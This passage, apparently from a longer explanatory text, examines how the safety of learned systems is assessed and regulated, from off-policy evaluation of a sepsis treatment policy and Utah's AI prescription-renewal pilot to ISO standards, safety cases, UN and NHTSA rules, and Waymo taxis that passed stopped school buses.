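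### The AI Clinician and its critics

The best-known attempt to learn a treatment policy from records is the "AI Clinician" for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, which Komorowski and colleagues published in Nature Medicine in 2018. It chose among 25 combinations of intravenous fluids and *vasopressors*, drugs that raise blood pressure, every four hours. They trained it by reinforcement learning on about 17,000 intensive care admissions and evaluated it on about 79,000 from other American hospitals. They estimated, using off-policy evaluation, that its decisions were worth more on average than the doctors'. They also found that deaths were lowest among patients whose actual doses matched its recommendations.

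A useless policy could also produce the second finding. If a policy recommended the same modest dose for everyone, the patients whose doses differed most from it would be those whom doctors treated most aggressively, and they were the sickest to begin with.

Gottesman and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, reviewed the available off-policy estimators and concluded that all of them were unreliable for managing sepsis. *Unifying Cardiovascular Modelling with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) explains how even a terrible policy can get a high score. Suppose that 80 patients in 100 are mildly ill and 20 are critical. Doctors leave the mild cases untreated, and 95% of them survive. They treat all the critical patients, and half survive, so overall survival is 86%. Now consider a policy of never treating anybody. Because the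 doctors treated all 20 critical patients, which the policy would never do, those patients get a weight of zero and the estimate comes entirely from the mild cases. The policy scores 95%, nine points better than the doctors, even though it would leave every critical patient untreated.

Something like this may lie behind a learned policy in *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2021), which recommended less aggressive treatment for patients with severe sepsis. A doctor would question that advice at once, but an average score conceals it. Jeter and colleagues (2019) therefore examined what the AI Clinician would have done for individual patients. They gave their critique the title *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" Learn Optimal Treatment Strategies for Sepsis in Intensive Care?*

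Later researchers have tried to make the estimates more reliable. One approach is to test the estimator in a simulator, where they can run the new policy and measure its true value. *Proximal Reinforcement Learning* (2021) does this for sepsis, with part of the patient's condition hidden from the analyst. The new policy's true value was lower than the existing policy's (−2.275 against −1.799), so a good estimator had to detect that from the existing policy's records.

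Another approach estimates how badly a policy could perform if the records are misleading. *Efficient and Sharp Off-Policy Evaluation in Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024) uses a number, Λ, for how far reality may differ from what the records imply, with 1 meaning not at all. In a sepsis simulator, one estimator's worst-case value for a policy fell from 0.53 at Λ = 1 to 0.34 at Λ = 4. Another estimator's rose from 0.39 to 0.53 between Λ = 1 and Λ = 2. That rise must be error, because a larger Λ allows more possibilities and so can't improve the worst case. The method is still useful because it can show when a policy beats the doctors only if Λ is exactly 1, which is little reason to trust it.

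A learned policy is also easier to evaluate when it makes only one yes-or-no decision at each step, because many more patients' care then matches it. Kalimouttou and colleagues (2025), in JAMA, used reinforcement learning only to decide when to add the drug vasopressin for patients in septic shock. Their rule would have given it to 87% of patients, compared with the 31% who received it from their doctors. Patients whose care happened to follow the rule were less likely to die, even after adjustment for how ill they were. However, their doctors may have known something that the records leave out. As of December 2026, there seemed to be no published randomised trial showing that a learned sepsis policy saves lives.

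### What a randomised trial settles

In a *randomised trial*, chance decides who gets which policy. This deals with hidden confounding because assignment doesn't depend on how frail a patient is, so frail patients end up in both groups in roughly equal numbers. It also avoids the problem with weights, because everyone had the same known chance of receiving the new policy and no patient has to stand in for nine others, as Carla did.

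Suppose 2,000 of 10,000 patients die under an old treatment policy, and 1,700 of another 10,000 die under a new one. Chance is very unlikely to explain a gap that large. The new policy is better for patients like these, with about 3 fewer deaths per 100 patients.

But the trial can't identify which patients the new policy saved. The policy may have saved 300 people and harmed nobody, or it may have saved 1,300 and killed 1,000 who would have lived under the old one. The totals would be the same either way, and no patient was in both groups. If a woman died after a prescription under the new policy, the trial is a good reason to think that following the policy was sensible, but it doesn't establish that the prescription was right for her.

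Researchers can narrow this down by comparing subgroups, such as people with kidney disease, but smaller groups give less certain results, and the same question remains within each group. A trial also tests the policy as people used it. MASAI measured the combined effect of software and Swedish radiologists, and the same software might do worse with readers who trust it too much.

In principle, Waymo could run such a trial by having its taxis pass school queues at either 12 or 17 mph, chosen at random. Suppose the faster speed caused one collision per 100,000 passes and the slower speed caused half as many. Waymo would need about 4.7 million passes at each speed to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Few parents would agree to the trial, and its result would not show whether a slower taxi would have avoided hitting the child in Santa Monica.

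### How the FDA handles devices that change

The FDA doesn't require a randomised trial for most devices. A maker can reach the American market by three main routes:

- *510(k) clearance* is for a device that is substantially equivalent to one already on sale.
- *De Novo* classification is for a new kind of device with low or moderate risk.
- *Premarket approval* is for the riskiest devices and demands the most evidence.

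IDx-DR took the De Novo route, according to *Determinants for scalable adoption of autonomous AI*. Once it was on the market, makers of similar systems could use the 510(k) route and compare their systems with IDx-DR, which saves a lot of repeated work. The risk is that the original evidence applies less and less as each new device is judged "equivalent" to an earlier one, although makers of eye-screening systems have continued to run trials. *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy* (Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of a later system, AEYE-DS, in three studies with more than 1,200 patients.

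All three routes were designed for products that stay the same, but companies regularly retrain learned components. Since 2022, US law has let the FDA approve a *predetermined change control plan* along with the device. Under the agency's guidance, the plan should describe the planned changes, give a protocol for making and testing them, and assess their benefits and risks. The maker can then release updates that follow the plan without submitting a new application. For example, a plan for an eye-screening system might allow retraining on new pictures, provided that sensitivity on unseen cases doesn't fall for any age group, but it wouldn't allow the maker to add screening for glaucoma.

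The choice of test in such a plan can affect whether an update looks like an improvement. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compares two versions of a breast-screening system on Norwegian records. The newer version gave its highest risk score to 93.5% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, up from 87.1%. For interval cancers, which came to light after screening, the share was almost unchanged, at 45.0% for the older version and 44.5% for the newer. A plan that measured only agreement with radiologists on the cancers they had found would have shown clear progress, even though the update was no better at finding the cancers that came to light later.

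In January 2025, the FDA issued draft guidance covering the whole life of an AI device. The agency asks makers to keep training and test data separate, report results for different groups of patients, and plan how they will notice a decline in performance after release. The guidance doesn't cover software that US law doesn't treat as a device, which may include programs that only advise a doctor who can independently review the reasons for the advice. That leaves the doctor to check the advice, perhaps while approving dozens of suggestions a day.

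### Renewing prescriptions in Utah

Utah has gone further and let an AI service issue some prescriptions itself. Since January 2026, residents have been able to renew about 190 medicines, including ones for blood pressure and diabetes, through a chatbot called Doctronic for $4. The Associated Press article *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that the state waived its usual rules for the pilot and that the FDA has signalled it doesn't plan to intervene.

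*Who renews your prescription?* (Nonalgorithmic, 2026) describes how the pilot checks the system's decisions against doctors' judgments in stages. For each group of medicines, Doctronic's own physicians review the first 250 requests before any prescription goes to a pharmacy, and the next 1,000 afterwards. The system then works alone and calls in a clinician only when its own rules require it.

Starting under supervision is sensible, but 250 renewals are too few to reliably reveal rare mistakes. If one renewal in 500 were dangerous, there would be about a 61% chance that the first 250 included no dangerous ones. The next 1,000 would very probably include one, but by then the patient might have taken the medicine.

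Doctronic says its decisions agree with doctors' 97% of the time and have caused no adverse events. That agreement means little if doctors approve nearly all requests, because a program that approved everything might also score 97%. The useful figure is the system's refusal rate on requests that doctors would refuse, which is a form of sensitivity. Agreement may also be inflated if the doctors saw the system's answer before giving their own, since people tend to go along with a plausible suggestion.

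The volume is also low. From January to September, the AI completed fewer than 600 of the 2,317 requests the service received. By the rule of three, 600 renewals without harm would only rule out a harm rate above about 1 in 200, and only if somebody had followed up the patients. If the system passes difficult requests to clinicians, as it should at this stage, its good record covers only the easier ones, and the 97% may not hold when it takes on more.

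Perrone (2026), in *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*, reports that eleven members of the state's medical licensing board asked in March for the pilot to be halted because they were worried about side effects and drug interactions. None of the five people overseeing the pilot is a doctor. The board members' worry points to a weakness in using a physician's review as the reference standard. A physician who reviews the same form answers as the system can catch a bad decision based on them, but not a problem that only an appointment would have revealed, such as a gradual rise in blood pressure since the last prescription.

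Utah could test for this by sending a random share of patients to an ordinary appointment after the AI's decision and recording how often the doctor changes the prescription. It could also randomly assign requests to the AI or to usual care, then compare hospital visits and missed doses. Convenience would count in the AI's favour in this comparison, because a patient who can't get an appointment may stop taking the medicine.

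## How car makers argue that the remaining risk is acceptable

Car makers collect many kinds of partial evidence, such as simulations, track tests and records of earlier driving, and argue from them that the remaining risk is acceptable. In Utah, doctors check an AI's first prescription renewals before any reach a pharmacy, but nobody could check a driverless taxi's decisions that way because the taxi acts on them within a fraction of a second. Its maker also can't wait for crash statistics on every software release.

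Vehicle standards define safety as the absence of *unreasonable risk*, meaning risk that is unacceptable in a given context by society's moral standards. A car can meet that definition and still hurt someone. The definition sets no numerical limit, so the maker has to work out how much risk society would accept and then persuade a regulator, an assessor or a court that the car stays within it.

### Broken parts, inadequate designs and bad training data

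The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) has separate documents for three sources of danger:

| Document | Source of danger | Possible example near a school |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Something malfunctions | The brake controller fails |
| ISO 21448 | Everything works as designed, but the design is inadequate | The car makes no allowance for a hidden child |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | The data or training is flawed | Few training pictures show children outside crosswalks |

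Under ISO 26262, engineers rate each fault by how badly it could hurt someone (1 to 3), how often the car is in a situation where the fault could cause that harm (1 to 4), and how hard it would be for the people involved to prevent it (1 to 3). The total determines how rigorously they must develop the part. A total of 10 means level D, the strictest, and totals of 9, 8 and 7 mean levels C, B and A.

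Suppose a fault could kill somebody on an ordinary street, but almost any driver could easily correct it. The total is

3 + 4 + 1 = 8,

which means level B. In a taxi without a driver, nobody can correct the fault, so the total rises to 3 + 4 + 3 = 10 and the part moves to level D.

This works for brakes and computers, which fail in ways that engineers can list. But nobody has reported a broken part in the taxi on 24th Street. ISO 26262 assumes predictable software and conditions that engineers can specify in advance, as Hodge, Paterson and Alexander (2026) point out in *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios for Safety Assurance*. ISO 21448 partly addresses this by requiring engineers to look for *triggering conditions*, the circumstances that expose a weakness in a design that is working as intended. A queue of cars that hides a child could be one.

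ISO/PAS 8800 applies to models that make predictions "without being completely defined by human knowledge". This includes neural networks but not programs that only follow pre-defined rules. In *What's Really Different with AI?*, Nolte, Salem and colleagues (2025) find this definition more useful than the one in the European Union's AI Act, which could cover almost any complicated program.

Nolte and colleagues also think engineers blame AI for too much. Neural networks have their own problems, but much of the difficulty comes from driving in a world that nobody can fully describe. That seems right for the Santa Monica crash, because a team that wrote every driving rule by hand would still have to decide how fast the car should pass the queue.

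They identify a gap between the documents, too. ISO/PAS 8800 assumes that engineers have already worked out what the whole car must do, and gives little help in turning that into a target for a learned component. Suppose a detector misses a child in 1% of pictures, and the car brakes too late if it misses her in three pictures in a row. If the misses are independent, this happens to

0.01³ = 1 in a million

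children. If the detector misses a child in every picture because of her unusual coat, it could happen to 1 in 100. The detector's score is the same in both cases, but the danger differs by a factor of 10,000.

### Looking for dangers nobody has thought of

ISO 21448 sorts situations by whether engineers know about them and whether the car handles them safely:

| | Known | Unknown |
|---|---|---|
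| **Safe** | Passing an empty school on a Sunday | An odd scene that the car would handle well, though nobody has checked |
| **Unsafe** | Low sun that hides a red light | A combination of events that nobody has imagined |

Engineers can deal with a known danger by changing the design or by keeping the car away from it. For example, Waymo restricted its cars' freeway driving in 2026 because they could enter closed construction zones at speed, according to an NHTSA recall notice. Engineers have to find an unknown danger before they can do either, and scenario testing is the main way to find one before the public encounters it.

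Testers begin with a description in words, such as "a child runs out from behind a stopped car". They then give each detail a range of values, such as 5 to 25 mph for the taxi's speed. To run the scene in a simulator, they choose an exact value for every detail. Eight details with ten values each make 100 million scenes, which would take one computer more than three years at one second per scene.

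Random sampling would waste most of the simulation time on easy scenes. Hodge and colleagues instead use one language model to write difficult scenes and a second to assess how realistic they are. After each simulation, the program either varies a scene that nearly caused a failure or tries something different. The researchers found more hazards this way than with the simpler methods they tested. Their scenes consist of obstacles and waypoints, so the result is only modest evidence that the method would work on a busy street.

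How can anyone tell how much is still unknown? One rough guide, the *Good–Turing estimate*, uses the surprises that have happened only once. If a fleet has recorded 500 surprising events, and 60 of them were the only one of their kind, the chance that the next surprise will be of a new kind is about

60 ÷ 500 = 12%.

That percentage should fall as testing continues. But it covers only the surprises the company notices, and it can rise again when the company moves to a new city or releases new software.

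Scenario testing, like the monitors used in aviation, needs a definition of "unsafe". If the simulated taxi passes the queue at 17 mph and no child appears, someone has to decide whether to record the scene as safe.

ISO 21448 offers one way to decide, a British legal principle that risk should be *as low as reasonably practicable*. A maker must keep reducing a risk until the burden of reducing it further would far outweigh the benefit. Slowing down for the queue on 24th Street would delay the car by only a second or two, so the principle may well favour slowing down, but nobody has published how often a child runs out.

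### A safety case for driving near schools

A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, describe its parts:

- A *claim* is a statement that is either true or false, such as "the taxi detects children who are in view".
- *Evidence* consists of things like test results and driving records.
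- An *argument* explains why the evidence supports the claim.

Makers usually divide a large claim into smaller ones. Here is how a company might divide the claim that its taxi "drives with due caution near schools":

| The taxi… | Evidence | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| knows when it is near a school in use | Its map and clock, checked against school records | No school missing |
| keeps to school-zone speed limits | Speed records | No breaches |
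| detects children who are in view | Tests on labelled recordings | An agreed miss rate |
| brakes quickly when a child runs out | Simulations alongside a reference driver model | Impacts no harder than the model's |
| allows for children it can't see | Its speeds past queues and parked cars | None agreed |

A reviewer can doubt any part of this. In the row about braking, the evidence may be poor, because simulated children may run more predictably than real ones. The argument may be weak, because braking well from 17 mph doesn't show that 17 mph was a cautious speed. The reviewer may also have a counterexample to the whole claim, such as the crash in Santa Monica. Safety engineers call such doubts *defeaters*, and a good safety case lists them with the maker's replies.

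Only the last row has no measurable criterion. A company could add one, such as "no more than 12 mph", but it would have to justify choosing 12 rather than 10 or 15. It could point to what careful drivers do or what a panel of parents would accept, but no standard specifies which of these should determine the limit.

The main claim is true only if every row is true, so a reviewer who gives the last row a 50% chance of being true can't give the main claim more than 50%, even if the evidence for the other rows shows that the taxi's detection and braking are perfect.

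### UL 4600 and the methods from York

The American safety organisation UL published UL 4600, a standard for driverless vehicles and other autonomous products, in 2020. Its main author was Philip Koopman, who proposed the test based on a reasonable driver. The standard requires a safety case and an independent assessment, and it contains long lists of things that engineers might forget. The maker has to address each item or explain why it doesn't apply. UL 4600 doesn't set pass marks for driving, so it wouldn't fill the empty box in the table, but an assessor could use it to insist that the company fill it.

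UL 4600 also calls for *safety performance indicators*, measurements taken after the cars go into service that can show a safety claim is false. For example, a company that claims its taxis stay stopped for school buses could count how often they don't. A high count would show that the claim is wrong, possibly before any child is hurt.

Researchers at the University of York have developed two methods for building the argument. One of them, SACE, covers a whole autonomous system in eight stages. Engineers describe where the system will operate, look for hazardous situations and decide how it should stay safe in them. They turn those decisions into requirements, check the design, deal with possible failures, plan for conditions outside the intended range, and verify the result.

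AMLAS covers a single learned component, such as the detector. Its six stages deal with the component's role in the system's safety, requirements, data, training, testing and use in the finished product. They resemble the steps of learning assurance in aviation, but each AMLAS stage also produces part of the safety case.

Using SACE and AMLAS together helps with the gap that Nolte and colleagues describe. SACE might produce a requirement that the taxi be able to stop for a child in view, and engineers using AMLAS would then have to justify whatever miss rate they set for the detector. SACE is less helpful on testing. Hodge and colleagues note that it encourages simulation across a wide range of scenarios but gives little guidance on how to do it.

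### Safety cases for language models

Developers of language models have also begun to write safety cases, but the older methods don't fit their products very well. Lee and colleagues explain that aircraft engineers specify what a system will do before they build it, whereas AI developers often discover what a model can do only after training it. They add that a company that builds a product on another company's model may find that the model has changed without notice, so the safety case no longer describes the current system.

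Many AI systems also do work that has no known correct answers to check against. For such cases, Lee and colleagues suggest arguing that the system is no worse than the people or software it replaces. This is practical, but often nobody tested those people or that software either. If a government office uses AI to assess bids for contracts, showing that the AI agrees with the staff doesn't show that the staff were choosing the best bids.

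They propose reusable templates for these arguments and a process for updating a safety case with new test results and monitoring data. Updating matters more, because driving software also changes often. Templates make it harder to leave out a step and easier for a regulator to compare companies. But a company could complete a template without having a good reason for choosing 12 mph.

### The aircraft that was supposed to be safe already

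In September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a surveillance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air, killing all 14 people aboard. Contractors and officials had finished the Nimrod's safety case the year before. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, found in 2009 that the safety case was full of errors and had missed the most serious dangers. The people who prepared it had largely assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for over 30 years.

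The MIT safety researcher Nancy Leveson argued in 2011 that safety cases encourage *confirmation bias*. An engineer whose job is to show that a system is safe will tend to look for evidence that it is, and to explain away signs that it isn't. This is a particular worry with car makers, because the company that writes the argument also wants to sell the car.

One bad safety case doesn't prove that the method causes bias. A team working through a fixed list of tests can also see what it expects, and may feel no responsibility for dangers that aren't on the list. Still, Leveson's criticism is plausible, and the remedies are worth using in either case:

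- Begin by trying to show how the system could hurt someone, as Leveson recommends.
- Write down before each test what result would count against the claim.
- Give independent reviewers the time and the data to look for defeaters.
- Keep checking the claims once the system is in use.

Haddon-Cave also wanted to rename safety cases "risk cases", so the people writing them would start by thinking about danger. Independent review probably helps more than a new name, provided the reviewers can delay a launch.

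### What the UN rules require of makers

The UN regulations of June 2026 depend heavily on safety cases. They cover systems that let people stop watching the road, including those that may ask a driver to take over again. A maker has to

- run a safety management system, which auditors check, from development until the cars leave service;
- test in simulation, on tracks and on real roads;
- show that its simulations are credible;
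- write a safety case showing that the system poses no unreasonable risk;
- monitor the cars in use and report on how they perform;
- fit equipment that records safety-related data.

A car maker might test a simulation's credibility by braking a real car from 17 mph on a track and comparing its stopping distance with the simulated one. If the simulated car stops in half a metre less than the real car, some of the simulation's near misses would be collisions on a real street.

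The regulations for automated driving systems (ADS) contain few pass-or-fail tests. In a meeting report included in GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* (2026), Japan's representative, who helped lead the drafting, explained that the rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring. This makes sense because a company can tune its software to pass a fixed list of scenes, and no list could include every street outside a school.

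The disadvantage is that the maker largely sets the tests by which its own car is judged, and approval authorities may differ in how closely they check the results. According to CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*, the forum adopted identical rules under two agreements. Under the 1958 agreement, a car approved in one member country can be sold in the others without further checks, so a weak review in one country could put cars on the roads of many. The United States, Canada and China take part only in the 1998 agreement, which has no mutual recognition. China has said that its national rules will be more detailed than the UN text.

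The 1958 version, UN Regulation 185, will take effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of the 62 countries, meaning at least 13, object. A legal notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July 2026, gives them six months to do so. Other reports gave a range of dates. In June, UN News expected the regulation to take effect in about a month. CLEPA's *Automated driving moves closer to deployment as UN adopts global safety framework* (2026), from the European association of car-parts suppliers, gave late 2026 or early 2027, and a UN official quoted by CTV News said January 2027.

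Objections on that scale are unlikely, because more than half of the members voted in June, all in favour. But the guidance on interpreting the rules won't be ready before March, so authorities could receive the first safety cases before they agree on how to judge them.

### How the United States oversees driverless cars

In the United States, no federal agency approves a car before it goes on sale. The maker certifies that the car meets the federal safety standards, which cover equipment such as brakes and airbags but include no test of how a computer drives. If a car turns out to have a safety defect, the maker must recall it. NHTSA can open an investigation, as it did after the Santa Monica crash, and can order a recall if the maker refuses.

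This system lets useful cars reach the road quickly, and the evidence comes from real streets instead of a company's predictions. But the public faces the danger while that evidence builds up. The system also depends on companies reporting what goes wrong. NHTSA (2026) is seeking approval to keep its reporting rules for automated cars for another three years, but shorten them to focus on the most safety-critical information.

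NHTSA now wants standards for driving behaviour as well. It plans to identify "behavioral competencies" for automated cars, and tests to measure them, before President Trump's term ends in January 2029, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026). The agency's head, Jonathan Morrison, wants objective standards so that a maker "can know with certainty whether or not the vehicle meets the requirements".

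That is nearly the opposite of the UN approach, although the United States voted for the UN rules. Objective tests are fairer to car makers and harder to get past with a persuasive argument. They work well for rules that can be stated exactly, such as stopping for a red light. A test of caution near schools would have to set an exact speed for a particular scene, and a car that passed could still go too fast in a slightly different scene. NHTSA could use both methods, with tests for the clear rules and a safety case for the rest.

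### Taxis that drove past school buses

Some driving decisions are wrong because they break a rule that everybody understands. When a school bus in Texas stops with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, other drivers must stop and stay stopped. Violations of this rule should be among the easiest mistakes to identify and correct.

On 22 September 2025, a Waymo taxi in Atlanta came out of a side street towards a stopped school bus. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) describes how the taxi stopped, then drove around the front of the bus, near children getting off, and down the other side past the stop arm. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October. The fleet was driving about two million miles a week, so the agency thought similar incidents had very likely occurred.

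Waymo explained the cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The company had designed its cars not to hold up priority vehicles, including school buses. That feature had caused no known problems until a software release in August changed how the cars predict what others will do. After that, a car that had stopped for a bus sometimes calculated that it was in the bus's way and started moving to clear the road.

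No part had broken, so this was the kind of danger that ISO 21448 covers. Two reasonable aims conflicted, and the software prioritized the wrong one. The failure also shows why a safety case needs checking after every update. An argument that was sound for the July software could have been out of date by September.

Waymo's monitoring recorded the first known case on the same day as the Atlanta incident. The company decided on a fix on 30 October and had installed it in all 3,067 affected vehicles by 17 November. At two million miles a week, the fleet drove about 16 million miles in the eight weeks between the first known case and the completed fix. Waymo's safety board then considered, among other things, how often human drivers pass school buses illegally, and decided to file a formal recall. Waymo filed it on 10 December. The company knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions.

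The school district in Austin, Texas, had counted 19 violations by then. In a letter NHTSA published, the district complained that five came after Waymo assured it on 5 November that software updates were in place. Some of those cars may not have had the fix yet, since Waymo was still installing it. In one case, a taxi drove on while a student was still in the road. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo considered its fixes sufficient and refused a request from Texas authorities to suspend service in school districts.

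The violations continued. On 12 January 2026, an empty taxi in Austin correctly stopped for a bus that was picking up students. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) reports that the car then sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the taxi drove past the extended stop arms. Correcting the car's priorities could not have prevented this, because a person made the mistake. A safety case that the car will stay stopped has to cover the remote staff as well as the software.

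Five human drivers passed the same bus, so the taxi did nothing unusual by the standard of the average driver on that street. This is a good argument for holding the taxi to a stricter standard than the average driver's behavior.

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a *recall query*, an investigation into whether a recall solved the problem, covering 2,895 vehicles. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) quotes the agency as saying that "a majority" of the incidents it had identified happened after 17 November 2025. The agency has kept the total number of incidents confidential.

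A majority of incidents after the fix doesn't by itself show that the fix failed, because the period after it was much longer. Suppose there were 20 incidents in the nine weeks before the fix was complete and 30 in the 50 weeks after. The weekly rate would still have fallen from 2.2 to 0.6, or by 73%, so the fix could have helped a great deal. But it didn't make the cars obey the rule every time, and a company can hardly argue that a few passes a month are acceptable when the law allows none.

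Driverless cars have also broken other clear rules. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports that on 30 November Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles because they had entered closed freeway lanes and failed to stay stopped for police hand signals. The second fault resembles the one with the buses, since in both cases the cars moved off again when they should have waited, but the cause may be different.

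Waymo says it has received no citations for passing school buses since March. That is encouraging but fairly weak evidence, because schools close for the summer and a citation requires a camera or a police officer to catch the car. The first case that Waymo's own monitoring found led to no citation. A count of how many stopped buses the taxis have met and how often they drove past would be much better evidence. To show with 95% confidence that its cars fail at fewer than 1 in 10,000 stopped buses, Waymo would need about 30,000 consecutive encounters without a failure.
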